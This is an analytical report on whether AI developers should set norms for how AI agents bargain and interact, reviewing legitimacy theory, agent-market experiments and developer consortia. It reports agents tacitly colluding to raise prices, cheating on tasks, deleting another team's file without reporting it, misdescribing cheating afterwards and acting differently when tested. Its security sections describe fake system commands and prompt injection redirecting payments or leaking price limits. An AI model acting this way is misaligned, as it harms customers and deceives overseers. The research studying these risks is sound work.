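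Releasing data would not be enough. A café chain could do little with a million negotiation logs, but a university team or a trade association might use them to discover that one developer's agents regularly got worse deals for small buyers. Buchanan and Keohane want independent groups like these, with interests that differ from the institution's, to check and interpret the information. A laboratory that depended on the consortium's grants would be a doubtful candidate. If an institution persistently withholds what outsiders need, outsiders may presume it has something to hide.

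The standard doesn't fully fit a body made up of companies, because it was meant for institutions that states create, and a consortium of developers starts without any state's consent. Keohane later adapted it for situations that lack both strong government and genuine democratic publics, so using it beyond its original setting is reasonable. But the missing consent is a reason to apply the other requirements more strictly. Governments could provide some of that consent by delegating a task, as they did when the Geneva Conventions gave the International Committee of the Red Cross a role in monitoring humanitarian law. Erman and Furendal use that example in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies* and note that such mandates typically go to civil society organisations rather than companies.

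*Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance* (Bernstein, 2011) raises a different objection. A body may satisfy the philosophers' criteria and still fail to satisfy the people whose acceptance it needs, since expectations vary by field and change over time. Bernstein compares the Kyoto Protocol, an intergovernmental climate agreement, with private bodies that certify goods such as sustainably produced coffee. The certifiers face much stricter demands for participation and open debate than state-led bodies do, and stricter demands than private bodies in economic fields. A consortium that sets rules for agents might face either level of demand, and much could depend on whether people come to see its rules as technical standards or as rules about fairness.

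### The case for a consortium

The best case for letting developers write the rules combines three claims: developers are entitled to decide, separately or together, how their own agents behave; they understand these systems better than anyone else; and almost any shared rule would be better than none.

The claim about control starts from the widely accepted view that a company may decide how its product works, and that customers who dislike it may go elsewhere. If one developer may train its models never to lie about a price limit, it is hard to see why five developers may not promise each other to do the same. The promise restrains their own agents and benefits outsiders who deal with those agents.

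A rule for dividing gains is different because it can't apply to one side alone. If the developer of the roaster's agent requires it to hold out for $200 of the $300 gain from the coffee sale, the café chain gets at most $100, so the developer has in effect made a rule for the chain as well.

The right to instruct one's own agents doesn't extend to joint rules that shift costs to people outside the group. A defender could reply that businesses impose costs on each other all the time, and that a roaster needs no democratic mandate to raise the prices it charges a café chain. But the chain can buy from another roaster, unless the developers behind most roasters' agents have agreed on the same demand. Competition law similarly lets each firm set its own price but forbids rivals to fix one together.

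"Own agents" is also a loose phrase, since the developer supplies the model but the agent works for the café chain. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) examines the constitution that Anthropic published in January for its Claude models, which describes how they should behave and why. The constitution ranks Anthropic's instructions above those of the businesses that deploy the models, and the businesses' instructions above those of users. Abiri credits Anthropic with being open about this, but argues that publishing a document doesn't make its writers accountable to the people it governs. If several developers agreed on a norm, they would build it into the café chain's agent as well as the roaster's. The chain could complain or change supplier, but it couldn't vote on the norm.

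Developers' expertise is a better reason to consult them than to obey them. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund calls inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy, and objects: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He argues that expertise can justify political authority only if the claim to expertise is generally acceptable, though it need not convince everyone. The economist Bryan Caplan replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a more satisfying answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that appealing to general acceptability comes close to assuming democracy in order to defend it.

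Caplan has a point about headcounts, but a consortium would still need to show that it knows best about the matter in question. Under the philosopher Joseph Raz's test, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, one party normally has authority over another if the second would better follow the reasons that already apply to it by obeying than by judging for itself. The café chain wants to avoid forged offers, and would probably do so more often if it followed the developers' rules for verifying them. It also wants cheap coffee, but a developer's technical skill is no reason to think that its rule for dividing gains would help with that, especially if the developer also sells to roasters. So by Raz's test, the consortium could have authority over verification but not over prices.

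There is some evidence that developers and the public would write different rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans to contribute principles for an AI model. Abiri reports that the public's list overlapped with the company's by roughly half and put more weight on impartiality and accessibility. A model trained on the public's list showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on the company's, and did equally well on language and reasoning tasks. The experiment covered one country and did not test bargaining, and the overlap between the lists is only a rough measure of how much they differ. Still, the result weakens the idea that public involvement must make the rules worse.

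Almost any rule may well be better than none, but that isn't a reason to prefer a consortium's rule to another. Buchanan and Keohane point out that everyone may prefer any of several institutions to having none and still disagree about which to support.

There are usually alternatives to rules set by a consortium. Companies already have contract law and the terms of the marketplaces they use. A standards body with wider membership could write a norm, or a government could take a consortium's draft and consult the public on it. A consortium's rules should be compared with the best of these alternatives that could be ready in time. If the others needed five years and agents were already cheating each other on a large scale, the consortium would have a respectable claim to set the rules.

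Buchanan and Keohane accept that a flawed institution may be legitimate if there is no workable alternative, the situation without it is bad enough, and it is able and willing to correct its faults. That supports temporary authority with a fixed end date better than a permanent role. The end date matters because a rule becomes hard to replace once agents everywhere follow it. A test of comparative benefit includes the difficulty of switching, so a mediocre rule could become harder to challenge simply because it came first.

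### Recommending, binding and refusing to deal

How much these weaknesses matter depends on what the consortium does with its rule. If it publishes the rule as a recommendation to everyone, outsiders are free to judge it on its merits. Bernstein argues that nobody has meaningful authority over people who decide afresh each time whether to go along. Expertise is nearly enough to justify such advice, provided the developers publish their evidence and disclose how they stand to gain. The advice becomes more like an order when its sponsors run so many agents that outsiders would lose a lot by ignoring it.

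The consortium could also bind its members, who would promise to train their models on the rule and accept penalties if they didn't. Their consent largely justifies binding them. Scharpf quotes a maxim of Roman law that people who have consented to something can't complain of injury from it. This assumes that a small member could realistically have refused. The members' consent also doesn't justify the rule to their customers or the companies that trade with them, none of whom consented. The members therefore owe those people either a rule that doesn't shift costs to them or a real part in writing it. A ban on lying about price limits would meet that demand fairly easily, unlike a rule for dividing gains.

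If members' agents refuse to deal with agents that don't follow the rule, the consortium penalizes outsiders who disobey, so it is ruling, in Buchanan and Keohane's sense, over people who never joined. Its defenders could appeal to the freedom to choose one's trading partners. That argument is good when one café turns away one roaster, but weaker when most of the market acts together. Grewal (2003), in *Network Power and Globalization*, argues that once a standard is dominant, the choice to adopt it is often free only in form, because no other option gives access to enough people. Grewal's examples are English and the WTO. Nobody has to learn English or join the WTO, but staying out is a serious disadvantage.

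Private bodies use market access to enforce rules. In *Can non-state global governance be legitimate?*, Bernstein and Cashore (2007) study schemes that recognise responsibly produced goods and track them along the supply chain. They consider these schemes the strongest private alternative to government regulation. That strength is a reason to demand more of such a scheme before accepting its authority.

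Whether the consortium may fairly turn away an agent also depends on the reason for refusing. Turning away an agent that can't show whom it represents protects anyone who might trade with it from fraud, but turning one away because it insists on an even split does not. Even a refusal for safety should rest on a published test for a specific harm, which any developer can take at reasonable cost. Someone outside the consortium should hear appeals, because its members compete with many of the developers they would exclude.

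### Six checks

The following six questions apply to any body that writes norms for how AI agents interact. A body that only makes recommendations can do badly on several of them without much harm. A body that binds its members needs good answers wherever its rules affect other people. If its members refuse to deal with outsiders, it needs good answers to all six.

- Who votes? The important people are those who can adopt or block a rule. If all of them work for frontier developers, buyers, sellers and smaller developers depend on their goodwill.
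- Whom does the body consult? Consultation is worth most when the body publishes a draft, takes comments before it decides and has to answer the main objections.
- What does it publish? Outsiders need the reasons for a rule, the test results behind it and the members' financial interests, in a form they can use.
- Who can appeal? An excluded developer or an injured customer should be able to take a complaint to someone independent of the members. Abiri argues that the remedy should be able to correct the rule as well as the individual decision.
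- Who audits? An auditor that the members choose and pay would be another friendly certifier. The audit should cover whether founding members pass the same tests as newcomers.
- Is leaving practical? A member should be able to resign, and an outsider to use a different rule, without losing most of its trading partners.

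## Experiments with AI agents from different developers

Rules for AI agents are worth having only if agents behave badly without them, in ways that rules could change. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether they do by putting language models into simulated markets and simple games. These experiments cover bargaining, cooperation, the spread of conventions and collusion against customers. Only some of them pair models from competing developers, and models have improved so quickly that most figures from before 2026 are out of date.

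### When one side has the better agent

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate the prices of real products, from electronics to houses. The models came from OpenAI and two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba (which makes Qwen). Each model bought from and sold to every other model and a copy of itself. Both agents had the retail price. The seller's agent also had an estimate of the wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget, which ranged from 20% below wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price. Each buyer-seller pair negotiated over 50 products at five budgets, for about 20,000 negotiations in all.

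More capable models generally did better both as buyers and as sellers, but the seller's model mattered much more. Changing the buyer's model shifted the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller's model shifted it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer.

To estimate the cost of the gap, Zhu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models as the weak ones. Compared with deals between two copies of R1, buyers with a weak agent paid 1% to 2% more, and sellers with a weak agent received 7% to 14% less. The comparison covers only the 39 cases in which all the pairings reached a deal. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so expensive property must dominate the results, which are a rough guide at best to small purchases.

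Other losses came from simple mistakes. The smaller Qwen model went over its budget in about 12% of cases and GPT-3.5 in about 6%, compared with less than 1% for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. Some buyers' agents with money to spare told the seller their budget, despite instructions not to reveal it unless necessary, and then agreed to pay more than the retail price. Buyers' agents also bargained less hard when they had more to spend.

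All nine models are well behind today's best, so their error rates are weak evidence about current agents. But the price gap between stronger and weaker models appeared again in a later test with real goods and owners. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude briefly interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy. Their agents then traded in the company's chat system with $100 each and no human involvement. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Afterwards the employees exchanged the goods from one of the all-Opus runs, in which their agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

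An Opus agent sold the same item for $2.68 more than a Haiku agent did and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price was only $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference, so people with the weaker model probably couldn't have closed the gap with tougher instructions.

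It is harder to tell whether the losing side noticed. Participants rated each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for Opus deals and 4.06 for Haiku deals. But ratings in opposite directions can cancel out, so an average near 4 doesn't prove that each deal seemed fair. Participants also ranked their results from the four runs. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result, a difference that could easily be chance.

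Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. A survey of 28 people could also have missed a modest preference. But these participants saw all their results side by side, while an ordinary customer, such as a café chain that overpays for coffee, sees only the price it paid.

The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues. Both models came from the company that ran the test, so the experiment can't show how Claude would do against a rival's agent. If the finding holds more widely, though, it weakens the argument that customers who dislike one developer's norm can switch to another developer, because customers don't switch over losses they don't notice.

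A hidden gap is a good reason to measure prices, but a weaker reason for a rule on how agents divide gains, since skilled human negotiators also get better prices and nobody forbids that. Narrower rules are easier to defend, such as one that forbids a seller's agent from asking for a buyer's budget and then raising its price to match.

An agent's speed may matter even more than its skill. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes a simulated market in which customers' agents search for a restaurant or a building contractor, question the businesses' agents and pay for one of the offers. The researchers tested models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba, running each experiment five times. When the search worked perfectly, the best models came close to the best possible result for customers.

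But every model strongly favoured the first offer to arrive, choosing it in 60% to 100% of cases. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first usually gives a 10- to 30-fold advantage. When GPT-4.1 chose a contractor, the first offer was still 4.5 times as likely to win as the third. Customers' total gain also fell when a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

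Some models were also much easier to cheat than others. Bansal and colleagues gave some businesses descriptions with invented awards, false warnings about rivals or text that imitated system commands. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of them. The fake commands often led GPT-4o and two small open-weight models to send every payment to the cheating business.

These shops and customers were synthetic, the results are for one model at a time, and newer models may wait longer to compare offers. Still, the bias towards the first offer is a clear example of a harm that a simple norm might prevent. A marketplace could release offers together, or a norm could require agents to wait a set time before accepting one. Neither would require anyone to decide how to divide the gains.

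### Cooperation between agents that can read each other's code

Tennenholtz's programs cooperated only with exact copies of themselves. Language models might do better, because they can read code that differs from their own and work out what it will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave 12 models the code of 239 programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, predicted correctly for 88% of the programs. It still predicted correctly for 84% after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings, so it was evidently following the code's logic and not just relying on the names.

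An error rate of one in eight is too high if agents refuse to deal with anyone they take for a cheat, though current models would very likely make fewer errors. The test would also have counted a program as cooperative if it cooperated for ten rounds and cheated in the eleventh. This matters for commerce because an agent that honors small orders and then cheats on a large one would pass in the same way.

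Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had models write the programs. Every player was a copy of Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Some copies had instructions to earn as much as possible, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting the other player, and some to deceive when that would earn them more. Each pair played ten stages, and before each new stage a player could read the program its opponent had just used. The researchers repeated the whole sequence ten times.

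The honest players lost only a moderate amount to the other two types. Only the players told to deceive made much use of feints, which are programs written mainly to mislead whoever reads them. The researchers also calculated which type would spread if successful types became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest players was stable, and so was a population of deceivers. In a harder game, where players collect coins on a grid, players that simply maximised their earnings displaced both.

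As Tennenholtz's work would suggest, readable code made cooperation possible but not likely. In the prisoner's dilemma, the outcome depended on the initial mix of players, which is an argument for asking developers to release honest agents.

Models from different developers didn't play each other in these games, and the players could read each other's full strategies, which most commercial agents can't do. An agent might still publish a short program for one negotiation, such as the steps it will follow in lowering its price, without revealing the model that wrote it.

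### How many agents it takes to change a convention

The two-thirds threshold in the coffee example came from payoffs chosen for illustration. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, measured such thresholds in language models, though for a much simpler choice. In their main experiment, 24 agents met in random pairs. Each picked a letter from a list of ten, and both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five meetings and wasn't told it belonged to a group.

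The researchers tested three of Meta's Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 20 to 40 runs for each. The populations settled on a single letter, within about 15 rounds for every model except the oldest. Some letters won more often than others, even with models that showed no preference on their first move. A developer that tested its agents one at a time would have missed this bias, because it appeared only after the agents built up different memories of past meetings.

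Ashery and colleagues then took populations that had already settled on one of two letters and introduced agents that always used the other. The share of committed agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the population had started with. The lowest figure came from Llama 3 70B, where one committed agent was enough in a population of 48, and the highest came from Llama 2 70B. Populations of Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. The Llama 3 runs used a larger population and a shorter memory than the others, which may explain part of this range.

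The low figures suggest that one developer could sometimes set a standard alone when the convention disadvantages nobody, as with a date format. They are a poor guide to a rule that favours sellers, because the reward in the experiment was the same for every letter and nobody lost by switching. Each population also ran on a single model, and all four models are now old. In a real market, one developer's agents might favour one convention and a rival's agents another. Ashery and colleagues left mixed populations to later work, so the share a consortium would need in practice is still unknown.

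### High prices without an agreement

Sellers can also settle on a convention of keeping prices high. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 agents set prices for two competing sellers over 300 periods. According to Lee's summary in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), the agents were told to maximise long-run profit and could not communicate, yet they soon charged more than competitive prices. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the instructions altered how much they overcharged, and the agents' written plans showed concern about avoiding price wars.

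That experiment used one developer's model throughout. Lee tested what happens when competing sellers use models from different developers. In each market, four sellers set prices for 200 periods. The models were the cheapest ones from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, each set to reason as little as it allowed. Lee ran 20 markets of each of 11 types. In four types, all the sellers used the same model. In six, two sellers used one model and two used another. In the last, each seller used a different developer's model.

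Each unit costs 1.00 to make. In competitive equilibrium the price is 1.33 and each seller earns about 0.08 per period. If the four act as one monopolist, the price is 2.05 and each earns about 0.20. The high price is hard to sustain, because a seller that cuts to 1.50 while the rest stay at 2.05 raises its own profit to 0.34 and pushes each rival's down to 0.08. Lee measures how far the sellers get with an index:

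(average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit. Lee's averages for eight of the market types, over the last 50 periods, were:

| Models used by the four sellers | Collusion index | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| Gemini only | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| DeepSeek only | 0.24 | 1.51 |
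| GPT only | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 |
| One seller from each developer | 0.02 | 1.41 |

The GPT markets have a negative index because prices in most of them drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying, which hurt both sides. The negative index does not mean that these markets were competitive.

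Mixing developers' models did not reliably lower prices. The average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The particular models in a market mattered more. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and then lowered its price, but it settled higher than the other models. Once the market had settled, it responded to a rival's new price cut with a cut of its own only 22% of the time. DeepSeek's sellers often competed hard with each other, but in markets with Gemini's sellers they followed Gemini's high prices, staying a few cents lower. They reached an index of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for Gemini's sellers.

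Customers did best with one seller from each developer. They got nearly all the benefit of competition in that market, but did no better than under a monopoly in the Gemini and Claude markets.

Larger models might behave differently, and Lee used only one set of instructions. Most of the effects of particular mixtures are also not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, and the ranking of developers will soon be out of date. But the risk to customers doesn't depend on that ranking. The Gemini and Claude agents wrote about cooperating or coordinating in about half of their notes. In four of the 20 Gemini markets, the price froze at 3.00 and the agents described the result as a stable cooperative equilibrium. A consortium that taught every member's agents to cooperate and avoid conflict could, even with good intentions, give sellers the shared rule they need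 to keep prices high. A norm of cooperation would therefore have to exclude cooperation between competitors.

Forbidding collusion may not be enough either. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (*Institutional AI*, 2026) studied markets in which two sellers decide how much of several goods to produce. The sellers can collude by dividing the goods between them instead of competing. The researchers tested six pairs of models, three of which combined different developers, with 90 runs under each set of rules. By Lee's account, the pairs from different developers colluded about as much as the other pairs.

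With no rules, half the runs ended in severe collusion. Written instructions not to collude brought no reliable improvement. The third set of rules added an outside system that watched the market's public results, applied penalties from a published rulebook and kept a permanent log. With this system, severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues designed the enforcement system they tested, and real sellers seldom publish their output. The ban on collusion was also only text in the agents' instructions. A norm that developers trained into their models might hold better, but the experiment didn't test that. Still, the system that worked could see the whole market, and a marketplace or competition authority is more likely to be able to do that than a developer. Even if developers wrote a norm against collusion, someone else might have to enforce it.

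### Can anyone test whether an agent follows a norm?

Models already behave differently enough to make testing worthwhile. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a file that another team was using and didn't report the deletion.

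OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that Gray Swan found a rate of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The two worst models in Gray Swan's figures were Grok 4.7, at 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 62.8%.

The tracker measures cheating on tasks. An agent that never tampers with a test might still bluff about its price limit when bargaining, so these figures don't show which developers' agents trade most honestly. But the two Google models are almost 55 points apart, so a developer's name is a poor guide to how its agents behave. A consortium would have to test each model, and probably each major update, rather than certify a company once and trust all its agents.

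Conformance tests would work best for rules about limits and promises. Zhu and colleagues could count breaches of a budget because they had set the budget themselves. A tester could likewise count false statements about a price limit, or offers that an agent makes but then refuses to honour. In a real sale the other side doesn't know the agent's limit, so most of this testing has to happen before release.

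Rare breaches take many trials to find. If an agent breaks an agreement with probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance of seeing no breach is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After 100 clean trials, a true rate of 3% is still barely plausible, since 0.97 to the power of 100 is about 5%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 clean trials. Lee's study used 176,000 calls to models, so 3,000 trials are manageable.

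A bigger difficulty is that an agent may recognise a test. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite earlier research showing that models can change their behaviour when they infer that someone is testing them. Developers could also train their models on the test, which is why Gray Swan keeps its test items private. A consortium whose members both trained the models and wrote the test would find it hard to keep the items from the people doing the training. It could publish the norm and the method and leave the items to an outside tester.

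Testers also can't rely on what agents report about themselves. All five models in the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, and when testers asked them about it afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time. The institute counts an action as cheating if it goes beyond the scope of the task or breaks an explicit rule. It finds these actions by having a language model read the full record of an agent's reasoning and actions. The institute checked this monitor against examples that people had found, and treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds because it may miss some cases.

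Such a monitor needs the complete record, so a rule on breach would also have to specify when each company must hand over its half of the logs and to whom.

Collusion is harder to test for because it depends on which other agents are in the market. DeepSeek's model had an index of 0.24 against copies of itself but reached 0.87 alongside Gemini, so testing it only against copies would not have revealed the higher figure. A useful test would have to cover combinations of models, and the 20 models in Gray Swan's comparison form 190 pairs.

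A rule for dividing gains is easy to test once somebody has chosen it. A tester who knows both limits in the coffee sale can calculate each side's share of the $300. But whether an agent that holds out for $900 passes depends on the rule, and no experiment can show how much a buyer's loss should weigh against a seller's gain, or who is entitled to decide. The buyer's discount in Zhu and colleagues' study is the seller's loss, so a success for one is a failure for the other. Asking users doesn't settle the question either, since the fairness ratings in Project Deal didn't reflect the difference in prices. An experiment might still give enough reason to reject a proposed rule, for example by showing that it costs buyers 5% or helps sellers collude.

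The experiments don't give developers a special claim to run the tests, either. Lee compared four developers' models through interfaces that any paying customer can use, and Gray Swan compared 20 models, most of them made by other companies. But developers can retrain a model that fails, which neither Lee nor Gray Swan could do.

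## What existing developer bodies have produced

Much of the case for letting developers write interaction norms depends on their expertise and speed. Frontier developers already work together in the Frontier Model Forum and the Agentic AI Foundation, and both bodies have published enough to test those claims. Their work can show which subjects competing developers agree on, how long agreement takes, and how much of the process outsiders can see. It can't show how good developers' rules for bargaining would be, because neither body set out to write any.

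### A forum of six companies

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) lists the same six companies as members.

The Frontier Model Forum's entry test has become easier to pass. The founders' joint announcement, published by Google as *Frontier Model Forum*, defined a frontier model as one that exceeds the abilities of the most advanced existing models. Taken literally, that excluded every model then on the market. The Forum now counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A company can therefore trail the leader by several months and still qualify, although the standard keeps rising.

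According to the Frontier Model Forum, a candidate must also publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and disclose its guidelines for handling them. It must show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, and that it supports outside research. It must take part in the Forum's activities and help pay for them for at least three years. These conditions are reasonable for a club concerned with AI safety, but they would be strange for a vote on how agents trade, because they don't require a company to know anything about contracts or small buyers, and they exclude every company that only uses agents.

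The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, a US tax category for trade associations and business leagues. Its executive director is Chris Meserole. The six member companies fund the Forum and fill its operating board, but its pages on funding and membership don't give the size of their fees. The Forum says that it does not lobby, though it responds to government consultations and testified at a congressional hearing in June. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists five consultation responses between September 2024 and March 2026.

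The founders promised more outside influence than this. They planned to establish an advisory board "over the coming months", with members from varied backgrounds, to help guide strategy and priorities. Three years later, the Forum's description of its governance mentions only the director and the operating board, and its list of announcements includes nothing about an advisory board. The founders may have dropped the plan or replaced it with informal advice. Either way, outsiders have no visible role in the Forum's governance. That matters little while the Forum publishes voluntary advice on testing models for biological risks, but a body that set rules for trade without giving outsiders a role would have no regular way to hear from buyers.

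The Forum's website lists five workstreams: AI-Bio, AI-Cyber, AI-Nuclear, AI Security, and Frontier Frameworks (developers' policies for managing severe risks). By the end of July 2026 the Forum had published 24 briefs, reports and research updates, mostly on these subjects. The founders had wanted it to focus early on a public library of tests and benchmarks. Its publication list includes several papers on how to test models, but no such library.

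The Forum's closest thing to a binding rule is an information-sharing agreement that its members signed in March 2025. It is voluntary and covers three kinds of information: exploitable flaws in models, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Members may use the information only for safety and security, for nine purposes that include detecting threats, evaluating models and improving safeguards. The Forum reports that the first year led to concrete improvements at member firms, but it gives no examples, so outsiders can't check this.

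Some of this could help companies whose agents bargain. If a developer discovered that a phrase made a rival's agents reveal their price limits, it could probably report the phrase as an exploitable flaw, and the rival could fix it before anyone used it against the café chain. But the permitted uses would not cover discussing what share of the gains each member's agents should win. Competition law would also be a serious obstacle to that discussion. The Forum had to set up legal arrangements to comply with antitrust rules even for sharing security flaws.

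### What the Forum has said about agents

In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, asked for views on the security of AI agents. The Frontier Model Forum's reply (2026) lists four main concerns: agents that take harmful or unintended actions, leaks of sensitive data, tampering with models during training, and unsafe configuration. It recommends five areas for research and guidance. The entry on interaction between agents is one sentence long: "Multi-agent interaction raises new risks, as well as opportunities for defenders." Another entry mentions in passing a lack of guidance on how multi-agent systems should interact securely.

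The government had asked about security, so it is no surprise that the Forum didn't address fair prices. But deception between agents with different owners is also a security matter, and the Forum neither described it nor suggested a remedy.

A longer brief, the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), followed in June. It lists the main dangers as prompt injection (in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads), the slow corruption of an agent's memory, and compromised tools. Its discussion of several agents working together is mostly about teams that divide up a task. The closest it comes to the subject of commitment is a remark that merchants and other third parties may be able to detect an agent's scope of authority. It doesn't explain how they would do that, or who bears the loss if they get it wrong.

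Some of the security advice still applies to bargaining. The Forum repeats a warning from the programmer Simon Willison about agents that have access to private data, read untrusted content and can communicate externally. An attacker can plant an instruction in the content that makes such an agent send out the data. An agent that negotiates has all three because its job requires them. The café chain's agent has access to the $1,000 limit, reads whatever the roaster's agent writes, and replies.

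One proposed safeguard is never to give an agent all three at once. The chain could keep its limit in a separate, ordinary program that lets the agent check only whether a particular price is acceptable. A malicious message then couldn't make the agent reveal the limit, because the agent would never have seen it, although the agent could work it out by checking enough prices.

The Forum also recommends hard limits enforced outside the agent's own reasoning, so that no message to the agent can override them. Such a limit might have helped the company that lowered its server budget from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation. If the payment system had checked the current budget at the moment of purchase, it would have blocked the payment. But the two companies would still need a rule about what an agent's statements commit them to, because blocking the payment would not settle whether the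 seller could hold the company to a price its agent had already accepted.

The brief is good evidence of expertise in attacks and defences. The Forum drew on security specialists inside and outside its member firms, and at least a dozen of the brief's 30 notes cite the members' own research or guidance. But through July 2026, neither the Forum's list of publications nor its two main texts on agents contained anything on bargaining, binding offers or breach.

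The Forum may deserve credit for keeping to subjects that its members know best and in which outsiders have little to lose. It says it deliberately kept its information-sharing agreement narrow, and similar restraint about commerce would be sensible. But writing norms for how agents interact would be a new job for the Forum, which has no record of similar work.

### A foundation with 300 members

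The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software such as Linux, launched the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. According to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), it began with three projects. Anthropic contributed MCP, the protocol that connects agents to tools and data. Block, the payments company, contributed goose, an open-source agent that can run on a user's own computer. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a standard file that tells coding agents how to work on a particular project.

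Membership grew from 49 companies at the launch to 146 organisations in February 2026 and 190 in May. By October there were 305, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four Projects to Reach 10 Hosted Initiatives* (2026). What members get depends on what they pay. The Agentic AI Foundation publishes its prices, which for organisations already in the Linux Foundation are:

| Tier | Dues | Part in decisions |
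|---|---|---|
| Platinum, limited to eight | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat on the governing board and access to every committee |
| Gold | $200,000 | May nominate candidates for a shared, elected board seat |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of employees | May nominate people for committees, join working groups and chair them |
| Associate, for approved non-profits, universities and public bodies | None | May take part and propose working groups, but has no vote or board seat |

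No Platinum places remain, so a newcomer can't buy a guaranteed seat. At the launch, the eight places went to Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Five of these companies, or their parent companies, also belong to the Frontier Model Forum.

The overlap extends to technical decisions. David Nalley, who chairs the foundation's board and works for Amazon, explains in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (2026) that the Technical Committee sets the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals, and that each Platinum member has one representative on it. The five companies that also belong to the Forum therefore hold five of the committee's eight places. They compete with each other and may seldom vote together, but if they did, and a simple majority were enough, the other 300 members couldn't stop them on the committee.

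Other companies have more influence in the working groups, where they can shape proposals before the Platinum members decide on them. Nalley describes seven groups, which any paying member may join and which send proposals to the board and the Technical Committee. In spring 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Working Groups*, their chairs came from Cisco, IBM, Shopify, Diagrid and Runlayer, all Gold members. None of the chairs came from a frontier developer, although OpenAI and Google each supplied a co-chair.

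Outsiders can also see more of the foundation's work than of the Forum's. The Technical Committee meets every two weeks, and anyone can attend or watch the recording. The projects' code and specifications are public. A participant on a web standards mailing list nevertheless called the foundation a "pay for access model" the day after its launch. In a reply titled *Agentic AI Foundation*, Cornejo (2025) said that established bodies such as the World Wide Web Consortium also charge fees, mostly to pay their staff.

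Cornejo is right that fees are normal, and the smallest companies pay far less than the largest. But the objection is stronger for rules of conduct than for software. A small café chain that wasn't yet a Linux Foundation member would pay $10,000 to join the discussion and have no seat on the board. The chain risks little by leaving the work to others if the foundation only maintains a file format. But if the foundation were deciding how agents divide gains, the chain would be paying to argue against companies with guaranteed votes.

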